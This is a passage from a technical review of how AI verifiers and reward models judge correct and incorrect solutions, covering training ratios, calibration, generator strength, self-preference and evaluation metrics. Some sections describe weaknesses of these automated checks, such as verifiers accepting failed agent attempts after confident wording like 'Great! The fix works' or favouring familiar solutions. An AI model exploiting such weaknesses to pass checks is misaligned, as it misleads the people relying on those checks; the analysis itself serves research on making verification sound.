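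Calibration error changes much more, from 0.080 at 2:1 to 0.349 at 1:8 for Flash. Matching the base rate could explain why 2:1 works best for Max, which succeeds 67.0% of the time, but not why it works best for Flash. Flash succeeds 51.6% of the time, so by that explanation the verifier trained at 1:1 should be the best calibrated, but its error was 0.132.

The theory can be tested more fully by working out how large the calibration error should be at every ratio. Suppose the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each class. The measured AUC then fixes the distance between them. If an otherwise ideal verifier meets a new base rate, all its scores are wrong in the same direction, so:

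predicted calibration error = |base rate − average score|

| Training ratio | Flash: predicted | Flash: measured | Max: predicted | Max: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.11 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.01 | 0.132 | 0.14 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.14 | 0.235 | 0.29 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.26 | 0.185 | 0.41 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.35 | 0.349 | 0.51 | 0.541 |

The prediction matches the broad trend, and at 1:8 it is very close for both agents. The mismatch between training ratio and base rate therefore seems to cause most of the calibration error at the extreme ratios. But where the two match, the measured error is still 0.12 to 0.13 instead of about zero, so something else also contributes.

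The 1:4 row is the oddest. Its calibration error is lower than at 1:2 for both agents, although in theory it should be clearly higher, and its selection results are also better. This could be due to chance or to which trajectories the researchers happened to draw. Because the total is fixed, changing the ratio also changes the number of successful trajectories. A 1:8 set has a sixth as many as a 2:1 set, so it probably covers fewer kinds of success.

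Shum and colleagues chose 2:1 for their later work because it gave the best overall results and used all their successful trajectories. They did not publish TPR or TNR for any ratio, but the bell-curve calculation gives an idea of both for Flash at a threshold of 0.5. At 1:1, both rates would be 71%. At 2:1, the TPR would be 88% and the TNR 52%, and at 1:8 they would be 8% and 99%. Real classes are unlikely to be so symmetrical, but the calculation shows that the ratio with the best AUC and calibration could easily have a large class gap.

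The amount of data matters at least as much for calibration. A verifier trained on 500 trajectories had an error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. When the verifier was trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories, selection could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failure that the verifier wrongly scores very high.

### Changing the generator and the tasks

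Shum and colleagues used 2:1 as their default ratio and then varied which model produced the training trajectories. They trained one verifier on trajectories from the agent it would judge, one on those from Claude Sonnet 4, and one on a mixture.

| Training trajectories from | Flash: AUC | Flash: calibration error | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUC | Max: calibration error | Max: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
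| The agent itself | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| A mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

The mixture has the highest AUC for both agents, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding. Its advantage of about 0.02 is nearly as large as the range across training ratios. The evidence for the mixture is weaker on selection, where it came first for Flash but last for Max. Calibration error for Flash ranges from 0.033 to 0.148 at a single training ratio, so a developer cannot infer calibration from the ratio alone.

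The source of the tasks affects ranking more than the ratio does. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on three collections of programming tasks, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, separately and in every combination. For Flash, the AUC ranged from 0.776 with SWE-Gym alone to 0.814 with SWE-rebench alone. For Max, it ranged from 0.736 to 0.774.

Combining two sources sometimes gave results outside the range of either source alone. For Flash, training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith separately gave AUCs of 0.776 and 0.781, while training on both gave 0.813. SWE-rebench and SWE-smith gave calibration errors of 0.076 and 0.033 separately, but 0.138 together. This could not happen if a verifier's score depended only on the class ratio and a fixed body of evidence, so the examples evidently also change which evidence the model learns to use. None of these comparisons includes accuracy on each class.

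### Two verifiers as sources of reward

The training mix can have a large effect when a verifier supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers, each trained on 20,000 trajectories. Verifier A improved selection by 4.7 percentage points and verifier B by 4.5, but when they were used as the reward, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

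A and B differed in more than their training ratios, which were 2:1 for A and 1:4 for B. A also learned from several generators and several task collections, while B learned only from Claude's trajectories on SWE-rebench. The separate experiments show roughly how much each difference affects the AUC. For Max, moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered it by 0.013 and using only Claude's trajectories lowered it by 0.023, while using only SWE-rebench raised it by 0.008. These changes add up to a drop of 0.028, less than a third of the difference between A and B. The ratio could explain much more of the difference in calibration, because moving from 2:1 to 1:4 multiplied Max's calibration error by about 2.5. No experiment changed the ratio alone and then trained an agent with the resulting verifier, so the cause of the collapse is still unknown.

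A later comparison has the same problem. The final verifier, SWE-RM, learned from about 100,000 trajectories. The "poorly calibrated" verifier it was compared with learned from 5,000 at a ratio of 1:2, again using only Claude's trajectories on SWE-rebench. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent trained with SWE-RM's scores solved 31.3%, and the agent trained with the other verifier's scores solved 15.0%.

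The best agent was trained with rewards from both SWE-RM and unit tests. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus SWE-RM's score, a finished attempt that failed them earned only the score, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt could never earn more than one that passed, even if SWE-RM wrongly gave it a high score. This agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on the tests alone.

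Good calibration helps training only if the scores also separate good attempts from bad ones. A verifier that gives every attempt a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing from it because the reward never varies. Shum and colleagues' theoretical argument for calibration, that calibrated scores produce on average the same training updates as the true labels would, therefore does not hold in general.

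### When the verifier itself learns by reinforcement

The ratio matters much more when the verifier is trained with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues' verifier began answering "False" to nearly everything when about 75% of its examples were incorrect, and sampling at 1:1 stopped this. Yet a ratio of 1:8 hardly affected the ranking of the software verifiers.

The difference probably lies in what each method rewards. Cross-entropy training rewards any score that moves closer to the correct label. A verifier trained at 1:8 may never give a score above 0.5, but it still lowers its loss by scoring a correct solution 0.3 and an incorrect one 0.05. Yang and colleagues' verifier received a reward only for its final "True" or "False". On a set that is 75% incorrect, a verifier with 70% accuracy on each class earns the reward 70% of the time, but would earn it 75% of the time by always answering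 "False". The evidence has to favour correctness by more than 3 to 1 before "True" is more likely to earn the reward. Once the verifier stops answering "True", it no longer gets examples of that answer being rewarded, which makes recovery hard.

Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in the final training set, and also kept only question–solution pairs with an accuracy rate below 60%. They added this filter to make the verifier pay attention to correct answers that are in the minority. It removes many easy questions, which changes the kinds of correct solution the verifier sees.

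The finished verifier helped with selection. Weighting a vote among 16 solutions by its scores gave 58.2% accuracy with the smaller of two generators, compared with 55.7% for an unweighted vote and 55.5% when the scores came from a verifier that had only been through the earlier fine-tuning stage. With the larger generator, the three figures were 63.0%, 61.8% and 62.2%. Without TPR and TNR, the experiment shows that equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions prevent a collapse, but not that they make the verifier equally accurate on both.

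Too many correct examples can also cause problems. *StepWiser* (2025) trained models to judge single steps of mathematical reasoning, and in one set of labels 70.2% of the steps were positive. The researchers discarded some positive steps to keep reinforcement learning stable. On this set the new judge was only slightly more accurate than a conventional classifier, though it had been clearly better on two other sets. The researchers suspect that discarding examples made the training data differ from the test data. The accuracy paradox alone may explain the smaller gain. If the test steps are still about 70% positive, a judge trained on equal numbers loses some overall accuracy by treating the two classes evenly. Separate accuracies for positive and negative steps would show whether this happened, but *StepWiser* reports overall accuracy.

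### A balanced verifier with both error rates

*CoVerRL* does publish both error rates for a verifier trained at 1:1. It trains a single language model as generator and verifier on mathematics problems without an answer key, in these steps:

1. The model answers a question 32 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct.
2. The model checks up to 8 of the solutions that reached this answer. If it does not accept more than half of them, the method drops the question.
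3. The method takes one solution with the rarest answer as the incorrect example, and the model checks it as many times as it checked the "correct" ones.
4. Each verdict that matches the assumed label earns a reward.

Balanced training raised the TNR of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the false rejection rate stayed at around 5%. The class gap therefore shrank from about 73 percentage points to about 45, but the verifier was still much better at recognising correct solutions than incorrect ones. These rates are for the filter in step 2, which takes the majority of several verdicts, so the rates for single verdicts may differ.

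The paper's overall accuracy figures allow a check on single verdicts. When a generator is rarely right, nearly all the solutions are incorrect, and overall accuracy is close to the TNR. Rearranging the formula for accuracy gives:

TNR = (accuracy − base rate × TPR) / (1 − base rate)

The TPR must lie between 0 and 100%, which sets limits on the TNR. *CoVerRL* reports how often three models judged their own answers correctly on AIME24, a difficult mathematics competition that they solve at most 16% of the time. Assuming that every answer received a verdict, the limits are:

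| Model | TNR before training | TNR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8–12% | 43–54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8–14% | 52–69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54–58% | 71–90% |

Both Qwen models accepted nearly every wrong answer before balanced training and far fewer after it. The three verifiers still had quite different TNRs despite the same 1:1 ratio, so the ratio alone does not determine how well a verifier recognises errors. The starting model also seems to matter, perhaps because some base models are more likely than others to accept solutions.

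Two features of the training set may help explain the remaining gap. First, the incorrect examples were solutions with the rarest answer, which are often strange, whereas the filter has to catch wrong answers that the model gives repeatedly. The TNR was only about 40% on wrong answers that made up more than 20% of the attempts. Second, the assumed labels were unreliable. About a quarter of the answers treated as correct were wrong early in training, and about 12% were wrong at the end. Because these were popular wrong answers, the verifier was learning to accept the errors it was supposed to catch.

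The researchers tried choosing the incorrect example at random instead of taking the rarest answer. The generator's accuracy went up slightly on some benchmarks and down on others. They did not publish TPR and TNR for this version, so we don't know whether more common errors would have narrowed the gap.

*CoVerRL* also reports a collapse in a comparison system without balanced sampling, built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its TPR fell almost to zero and its TNR rose to nearly 100%. According to the paper, the verifier learned too much from the incorrect solutions in its training data because they varied widely, while the correct ones resembled one another. Yang and colleagues saw a similar collapse, but this one is weaker evidence about the class ratio because the comparison system also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

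### Does balanced reinforcement learning correct itself?

*CoVerRL* argues that balanced sampling makes training concentrate on whichever class the verifier judges worse, until it judges both equally well. Its algorithm, GRPO, has the verifier judge the same material several times, then divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a solution. Changing the log-odds of acceptance by a small amount changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives the strength with which training pushes the log-odds:

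push = √(p(1 − p))

Training pushes the verifier towards accepting correct solutions and rejecting incorrect ones. The push is strongest, at 0.5, when the verifier is equally likely to accept or reject a solution. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 78% of incorrect ones, roughly where the Qwen3 verifier began. The push is then 0.22 for correct solutions and 0.41 for incorrect ones, so training does push harder on the incorrect solutions.

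The argument is limited, because the push also weakens when the verifier is confidently wrong. If the verifier accepts an incorrect solution 99% of the time, the push is only 0.10. Training therefore does little to correct the verifier on the most convincing errors, where correction is most needed.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on all incorrect solutions being alike. If they were, the two pushes would cancel only when TPR and TNR were equal (or when the verifier could not tell the classes apart). In the earlier example, however, 70% of incorrect solutions contain obvious errors and 30% contain plausible ones. If the verifier accepts each correct solution with probability 97%, each obvious error with probability 1.5% and each plausible error with probability 91%, the upward push is about 0.17 and the downward push averages 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.29, also about 0.17.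 The two almost cancel, so training has hardly any tendency to make the verifier stricter overall, although its TPR is 25 points above its TNR. The verifier could still improve by learning to recognise plausible errors, but having equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions does not provide the evidence it needs to do so.

The paper's comparison with preference training has a similar weakness. Its derivation assumes that the verifier is already about equally good at accepting correct solutions and rejecting incorrect ones, which is what balanced sampling is meant to achieve.

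### Choosing better examples

If plausible errors are the main problem, improving the examples may help more than changing their number. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested one way to do this in mathematics. Its training data include proposed errors, which are claims that a solution goes wrong at a particular point. Such a claim can be false even when the solution is wrong, so the researchers checked the claims individually using reference material.

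They compared verifiers trained with and without this check, setting each threshold so that the verifier rejected 5% of correct solutions. This fixed the TPR at 95%, so any improvement had to appear in the TNR.

| Test set | TNR without the check | TNR with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The gain on H2V is smaller than the variation between runs, but the other two gains are larger. The class gap differs between test sets by more than any of these gains. With the check, it is about 5 points on Putnam100 and 33 on FirstProof-Eval, for verifiers trained in the same way and held to the same TPR. Cleaner examples help narrow the gap, but the difficulty of spotting the errors affects it more.

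*AceMath* (2024) gives earlier, less direct support for choosing examples carefully. A verifier trained on solutions picked using scores from a reward model was more accurate on average than one trained on randomly picked solutions. Accuracy here means the share of the verifier's selected answers that were correct, so it does not show which class benefited.

### From benchmarks to everyday use

The training sets described so far all consist of attempts at prepared problems. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier trained on such attempts works on everyday programming. They had records of about 38,000 real conversations between users and coding agents.

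Real conversations have no unit tests to check whether the agent succeeded, so the researchers used two substitutes. One was whether the project's maintainers accepted ("merged") the agent's changes, and the other was code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final version. Only 6% of the pieces of work had a merge label, and only 4% had a survival label.

A verifier trained only on SWE-Gym trajectories did no better than guessing at predicting whether code would be merged (AUC 0.48) or survive (AUC 0.45). Verifiers trained on real conversations reached 0.64 and 0.69. Part of the failure comes from the change in what the verifier has to predict, since maintainers can reject code that works and keep code that has faults. On benchmarks, unfinished work and too little testing or debugging were associated with success rates 15 to 21 percentage points lower, but these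 associations were weaker and less consistent in real conversations.

The published recall (TPR) of the SWE-Gym verifier is 100% on the real conversations and 99% on SWE-bench, but these figures must come from a threshold much lower than 0.5. In another test on SWE-bench, the verifier scored up to 8 attempts in turn and stopped at the first to score above 0.5. It went through 5.12 attempts on average, although more than half of the attempts were correct. If it had accepted 99% of correct attempts at that threshold, it would have needed fewer than two on average. The published recall is therefore little help in estimating the class gap at 0.5.

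The verifier also did not work reliably when the generator changed. Wang and colleagues used it to choose among attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that the agents solved only some of the time. Choosing from 4 attempts, it beat random choice by 3.9 percentage points for Sonnet but did 8.8 points worse than random for Opus. When it chose from 8 attempts pooled from both models, it did 12.3 points worse. A likely reason is that it scored one model's failures above the other's successes, perhaps because of their style.

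Training on real conversations was not enough to fix this. A verifier that learned only from outcomes still did 8.1 points worse than random choice on Opus. The best verifier also learned to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. It beat random choice on each model separately, and by 15.9 points on the two together.

The definition of success also made a large difference. Using the same conversations and the same 24 descriptions, the researchers trained one verifier to count work as successful if at least half of its code survived, and another to count work as successful only if all of its code survived. The AUC for code survival was 0.54 with the looser definition and 0.69 with the stricter one. The stricter definition changes the ratio of the two classes in the training set, but it also moves partly successful work into the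 unsuccessful class, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the ratio alone.

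## Experiments that change what the verifier judges or sees

A verifier's class gap can change a great deal even when its training doesn't. Researchers have shown this by testing the same verifiers on harder problems and on solutions from stronger generators. A related experiment trained otherwise similar verifiers on different parts of an agent's trajectory to find out which parts they rely on.

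### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. These were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in three domains: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning from text. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it.

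From each model's 64 attempts at a problem, the researchers took 8 for judging, 4 correct and 4 incorrect where possible. If a model had fewer than 4 correct attempts, they kept all of those and filled the remaining places with incorrect ones, and they did the reverse on easy problems. Each verifier received the problem and one solution but no reference answer. It wrote an explanation and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

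These verifiers were prompted, so there was no ratio of correct to incorrect training examples to balance. The study shows how large an accuracy gap the judged material alone can create, but not how much of that gap training would remove.

### Harder problems bring more false rejections

When Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, in every domain and model family. TNR had no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier in this study falsely rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest.

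The researchers attribute this to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, wrote that only one particular ball would work, gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the correct solution.

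A simple calculation shows why this habit would affect TPR much more than TNR. Suppose a verifier accepts a solution only if it matches the verifier's own answer. For a given problem, let q be the probability that the verifier's answer is right. Let c be the probability that the verifier and the generator give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Then:

TPR = q

TNR = 1 − (1 − q) × c

c is small when there are many possible answers. If c is 0.1, a hard problem with q = 0.4 gives a TPR of 40% and a TNR of 94%, while an easy problem with q = 0.95 gives a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 99.5%. The difference in difficulty changes the TPR by 55 points but the TNR by only 5.5.

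A verifier can do worse than guessing when there are few possible answers. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, its TPR is 0%. If the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, TNR is 50%, so balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why some verifiers had a balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning problems, many of which had only three or four options.

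A larger test of the explanation examined GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini read the explanations GPT-4o gave for its false rejections and judged whether GPT-4o had produced any solution of its own and, if so, whether that solution's reasoning contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections met both conditions, and the share was lower on easier problems.

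This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions told GPT-4.1-mini to count any reasoning that contradicted the answer key as mistaken. A verifier that argues against a correct answer will usually contradict the key, whatever first made it doubt the solution. It also leaves the other 60.9% of false rejections unexplained.

Verifiers do more than compare answers. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. If they had only compared answers, with c at 0.1, Qwen3-32B would have been about 11 points ahead. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy on those problems differed by about 10 points.

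### Stronger generators bring more false acceptances

Comparing verdicts on different generators' solutions is difficult because a weak model may never solve a hard problem and a strong one may never fail an easy one. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured TPR only on problems that every generator solved at least once, and TNR only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly chose one solution per generator, and they averaged the results over eight such random choices.

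TNR fell sharply as the generators became stronger. In mathematics, the Qwen2.5-72B verifier's TNR fell from 0.68 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 on solutions by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three domains. TPR was mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1.0 with the strongest generators.

The class gap therefore widens as the generator improves, but the difference between the published TPR and TNR overstates it. The TPR figures exclude the hardest problems, where false rejections are most common, and the TNR figures exclude the easiest.

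Strong generators reportedly make fewer surface errors, meaning contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. In one example, the task is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then included the odd sums too and gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and calculated 13/18 itself.

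On the same problem, GPT-4o missed that both people could pick 2, but otherwise reasoned consistently to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B had found the right answer when it judged Llama's solution, yet here it followed GPT-4o's argument and accepted the solution. Pure answer comparison cannot explain such cases, since on any one problem it gives a TNR at least as high as the TPR.

GPT-4.1-mini then checked 98,782 incorrect solutions for surface errors and found fewer such errors in solutions from stronger generators. This supports the assumption, made in the earlier example with obvious and plausible errors, that a better generator's remaining errors are mostly plausible. It does not prove that verifiers are responding to surface errors, because strong and weak generators also differ in style, length and choice of method. A more direct test would compare incorrect solutions from a single generator with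 and without surface errors.

Wrong labels may explain a small part of the fall in TNR. If a problem's answer key is wrong, every generator is recorded as failing it, so the problem always qualifies for the TNR measurement, and a strong generator's "errors" on it may actually be correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. But mislabelled solutions would have to make up about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors to lower TNR from 68% to 17% on their own.

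Qwen2.5-72B's TNR still fell with stronger generators, whether the model was prompted to solve the problem first or to check step by step. A much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, showed the same decline.

Verifiers therefore help weaker generators more. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. The gain from filtering was largest for generators of low to medium strength, whose errors GPT-4o could still recognise.

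A generator also becomes stronger during reinforcement learning, often while its verifier stays the same. A TNR measured at the start of training may therefore overstate the verifier's TNR at the end. *Checking the Checkers* points out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of solutions.

### Reasoning models and familiar solutions

Longer reasoning reduces some of these errors but does not remove the pattern. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. TPR again rose on easier problems. TNR now rose on them too, but it still fell as the generators became stronger.

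*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar result with more capable models on open-ended advanced mathematics, counting errors step by step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled almost everything as correct, so it had a high TPR but missed errors in the stronger models' work. The two studies share some authors, so the replication is not fully independent.

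Generators can differ in model family as well as strength. The largest fall that Zhou and colleagues highlight, from 0.68 to 0.17, is between a Llama generator and a Qwen one, and the verifier was also a Qwen model. Some of the extra false acceptances may come from the verifier's familiarity with Qwen-style solutions.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for such an effect. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing embeddings of the text. Verifiers accepted more incorrect solutions from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more incorrect solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

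Training for reasoning made this worse in both Qwen families that Lu and colleagues examined. The reasoning-trained models falsely rejected fewer of their own correct solutions than the base models did but falsely accepted more of their own incorrect ones, and both changes widen the accuracy gap between the classes.

Similarity could still be a side effect of strength if strong models tend to write alike. *Verification Mirage* separates the two more carefully, using questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six models' outputs, without being told which model wrote each one. The statistical analysis accounted for some verifiers being generally lenient and some generators' errors being harder to spot. Even so, verifiers had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when they had produced it themselves.

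Familiarity can also affect how verifiers judge correct solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a TPR of 92.9% on its own work and 85.1% on GPT-5's. This fits the theoretical suggestion that verifiers may reject correct solutions written in an unfamiliar way, though the two models may also have solved different problems.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a verifier's false acceptance rate should be measured on errors from the generator it will judge, not on artificial errors or another model's. The paper treats each incorrect solution as having its own probability of acceptance. Suppose this probability averages 30% and a solution must pass five checks. If every incorrect solution had a 30% chance of passing each check, about 0.2% would pass all five. If the verifier instead always accepted 30% of incorrect solutions and always rejected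 the rest, 30% would pass, however many checks there were.

The kind of task also matters, and can reverse the gap. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. For every model, the programs were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. Average TPR was 40.2% on code tasks but 79.2% on tasks about tool calls. A program that checks fixed conditions can easily be too strict, so these results may be weak evidence about learned verifiers, but they show how much TPR can vary between tasks when the same models write the programs.

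### Does training on the right generator help?

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the generator experiment with trained verifiers. Its judges compare a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, both from the same generator, and choose the better one. Every training set therefore has exactly a 1:1 ratio of correct to incorrect solutions, overall and for each problem and generator.

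On olympiad-style mathematics, the researchers sorted nine generators into a weak group (17–26% of problems solved) and a strong group (42–50%). They trained three models as judges in three different ways. All the judges trained on weak generators' solutions were less accurate on strong generators' solutions, even though the classes had been thoroughly balanced.

Retraining judges on strong generators' solutions always helped. The gain was small with ordinary fine-tuning and largest with direct preference optimisation, which raised the accuracy of the biggest judge, Mistral-24B, by 7.6 percentage points. On weak generators' solutions, the retrained judges did about as well as judges trained on those solutions.

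The judges were also usually less accurate on new questions than on new solutions to questions from their training set. They had apparently learned something about particular questions, perhaps the answers, as well as how to judge solutions. Tests that reuse training questions will overstate a verifier's accuracy.

None of these results shows whether the trained judges lost accuracy on correct or on incorrect solutions, because choosing the better of two solutions is a ranking task.

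### Taking away parts of the trajectory

A software agent's trajectory gives a verifier far more to judge than a mathematics solution does. It contains the agent's commands, their outputs, the agent's written thoughts and the patch, which is the final change to the code. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a verifier depends on each.

They followed SWE-Gym's recipe, mixing trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some from their own agent and keeping equal numbers of successes and failures, 5,700 in total. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer YES or NO, training separate versions on different inputs. Each version then chose among the agent's 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified.

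| What the verifier sees | Accuracy | Best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |

For comparison, the agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, and a perfect verifier would have reached 64.4%.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, when it should be judging the patch. The table only partly supports this. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by 3 points, most of the 3.8 points lost by removing the whole trajectory. But it lowered the selection result by only 1.4 points (7 of 500 tasks), compared with 5.2 points for removing the whole trajectory. The commands and their outputs seem to matter more than the thoughts for choosing between attempts.

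The difference may arise because the agent's thoughts reveal how hard a task is, for instance when the agent writes that it is confused. Knowing the difficulty improves the verifier's accuracy across tasks but doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task.

A verifier that cannot run the code may get a lot of information from the output of tests that the agent ran, so using the trajectory is not necessarily a fault. The experiment also does not show how well a verifier could do from the commentary alone, because all three versions in the table include the patch. The *R2E-Gym* project page incorrectly describes one of the comparisons as removing it.

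The researchers also examined one failed attempt at a task from the sympy mathematics library, which the verifier had wrongly accepted. They measured attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input, when the verifier predicted YES. The two passages with the most attention were the agent's summaries, which included the phrases "successfully reproduced the issue" and "Great! The fix works."

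This shows where the model's attention went in a single case. It does not show that the confident wording caused the verdict, because a passage can receive attention without changing the answer, and there is no comparison with a successful attempt. The agent had also run its own tests, which printed "SUCCESS", and this could also have influenced the verdict. A better experiment would keep the patch and test outputs, rewrite the confident remarks in a neutral tone, and count how many verdicts changed.

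Such an experiment would need to count correct and incorrect attempts separately. If successful agents usually sound more confident, a verifier that relies on tone will accept confident failures, which lowers TNR, and reject hesitant successes, which lowers TPR. Which effect is larger depends on how common confident failures and hesitant successes are.

Jain and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 71.82% but no accuracy for each class, so the gap between the classes could be large in either direction. If the test attempts succeeded as often as the agent's single attempts, 34.4% of the time, a verifier that rejected everything would be right 65.6% of the time, and an accuracy of 71.82% could mean a TPR of 100% with a TNR of 57%, or a TPR of 18% with a TNR of 100%.

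## Audits of existing verifiers and the measures they use

Several audits of existing verifiers have published both TPR and TNR, which Jain and colleagues did not. Most found verifiers that accept far too many incorrect solutions, although some verifiers trained for verification reject too many correct ones. How large the gap between the two rates appears also depends on the measure and the test set.

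### What the usual measures hide

Take an imaginary verifier with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 35%. It meets one test set in which 80% of the solutions are correct and another in which 20% are:

| Measure | 80% correct | 20% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 47% |
| Precision | 85% | 27% |
| F1 | 90% | 42% |
| Signed bias | +9 points | +51 points |
| Skewness | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% |
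| Balanced F1 | 51% | 51% |
| Class gap | +60 points | +60 points |

The verifier is equally good at recognising each class on both sets, yet the first five measures change a great deal. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct solutions accepted / (2 × correct solutions accepted + false acceptances + false rejections)

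The F1 formula does not count incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects. When 80% of the solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of 89%, only a point below the imaginary verifier's.

Good recall and precision can hide a low TNR, as in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which tested general models as judges of agents that use websites and desktop software. The baseline judge had a recall (TPR) above 90% and the best precision so far on AgentRewardBench, a public benchmark for such judges, but it missed about half of the failed attempts.

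AUC does not depend on the base rate, but neither AUC nor best-of-k results show the gap between a verifier's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, however large it is. The verifier described earlier, for example, had a perfect AUC and a TNR of 0%.

### Balanced F1, signed bias and skewness

*Hard2Verify* reports the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which it calls Balanced F1:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

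A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a Balanced F1 of zero. ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark of step checking in mathematics, calls Balanced F1 "F1", so readers can easily mistake it for the ordinary measure.

The two balanced measures together reveal the size of the gap, because:

Balanced F1 = balanced accuracy − (class gap)² / (4 × balanced accuracy)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 has a balanced accuracy of 70.6% and a Balanced F1 of 60.4% on the steps in *Hard2Verify*. The formula gives a gap of 54 points between TPR and TNR, which agrees with the published TPR of 97.5% and TNR of 43.7%. It does not show which rate is higher, because swapping the two rates would leave both scores unchanged.

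Signed bias does give a direction. Andrade and colleagues count an accepted or successful attempt as 1 and any other as 0, subtract the label from the verdict, and take the average. For yes/no verdicts this is:

signed bias = (false acceptances − false rejections) / all solutions = share accepted − share correct

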